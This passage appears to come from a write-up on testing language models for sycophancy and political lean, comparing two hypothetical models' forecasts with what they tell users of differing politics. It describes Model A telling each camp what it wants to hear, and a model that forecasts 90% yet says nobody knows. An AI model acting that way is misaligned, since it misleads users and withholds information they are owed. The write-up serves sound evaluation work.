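| Probability conveyed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 42% | 42% |
| Plain answer, no politics given | 43% | 60% |
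| Plain answer to an opponent of the tariffs | 60% | 61% |
| Plain answer to a supporter of the tariffs | 25% | 59% |

A forecasting test would rate the two models as equally accurate. Model A tells users what they want to hear, so it misleads both camps, although its errors nearly cancel on average. Model B gives everyone much the same answer, but it leans about 20 points left in conversation. These faults need different remedies, and training on forecasting scores might not fix either.

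Some plain answers, such as "Economists disagree," will convey no probability. Testers should report how often this happens for each kind of user. A model that forecasts 90% but tells the public that nobody knows is withholding useful information, even if every sentence in its answer is true.

Testers can use the same design to examine causal claims. They could ask a model in conversation why murders fell, then ask it to forecast murders in cities that are hiring police and in cities that are cutting them. If the model answers that police numbers were decisive but gives both groups the same chance of a fall, its forecasts don't match its explanation. There may be a good reason for the mismatch, such as cities hiring police when crime is about to rise, so testers should ask the model to explain it. Even if the forecasts and explanation match, the model may be wrong about the police, because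 the same error can affect both.
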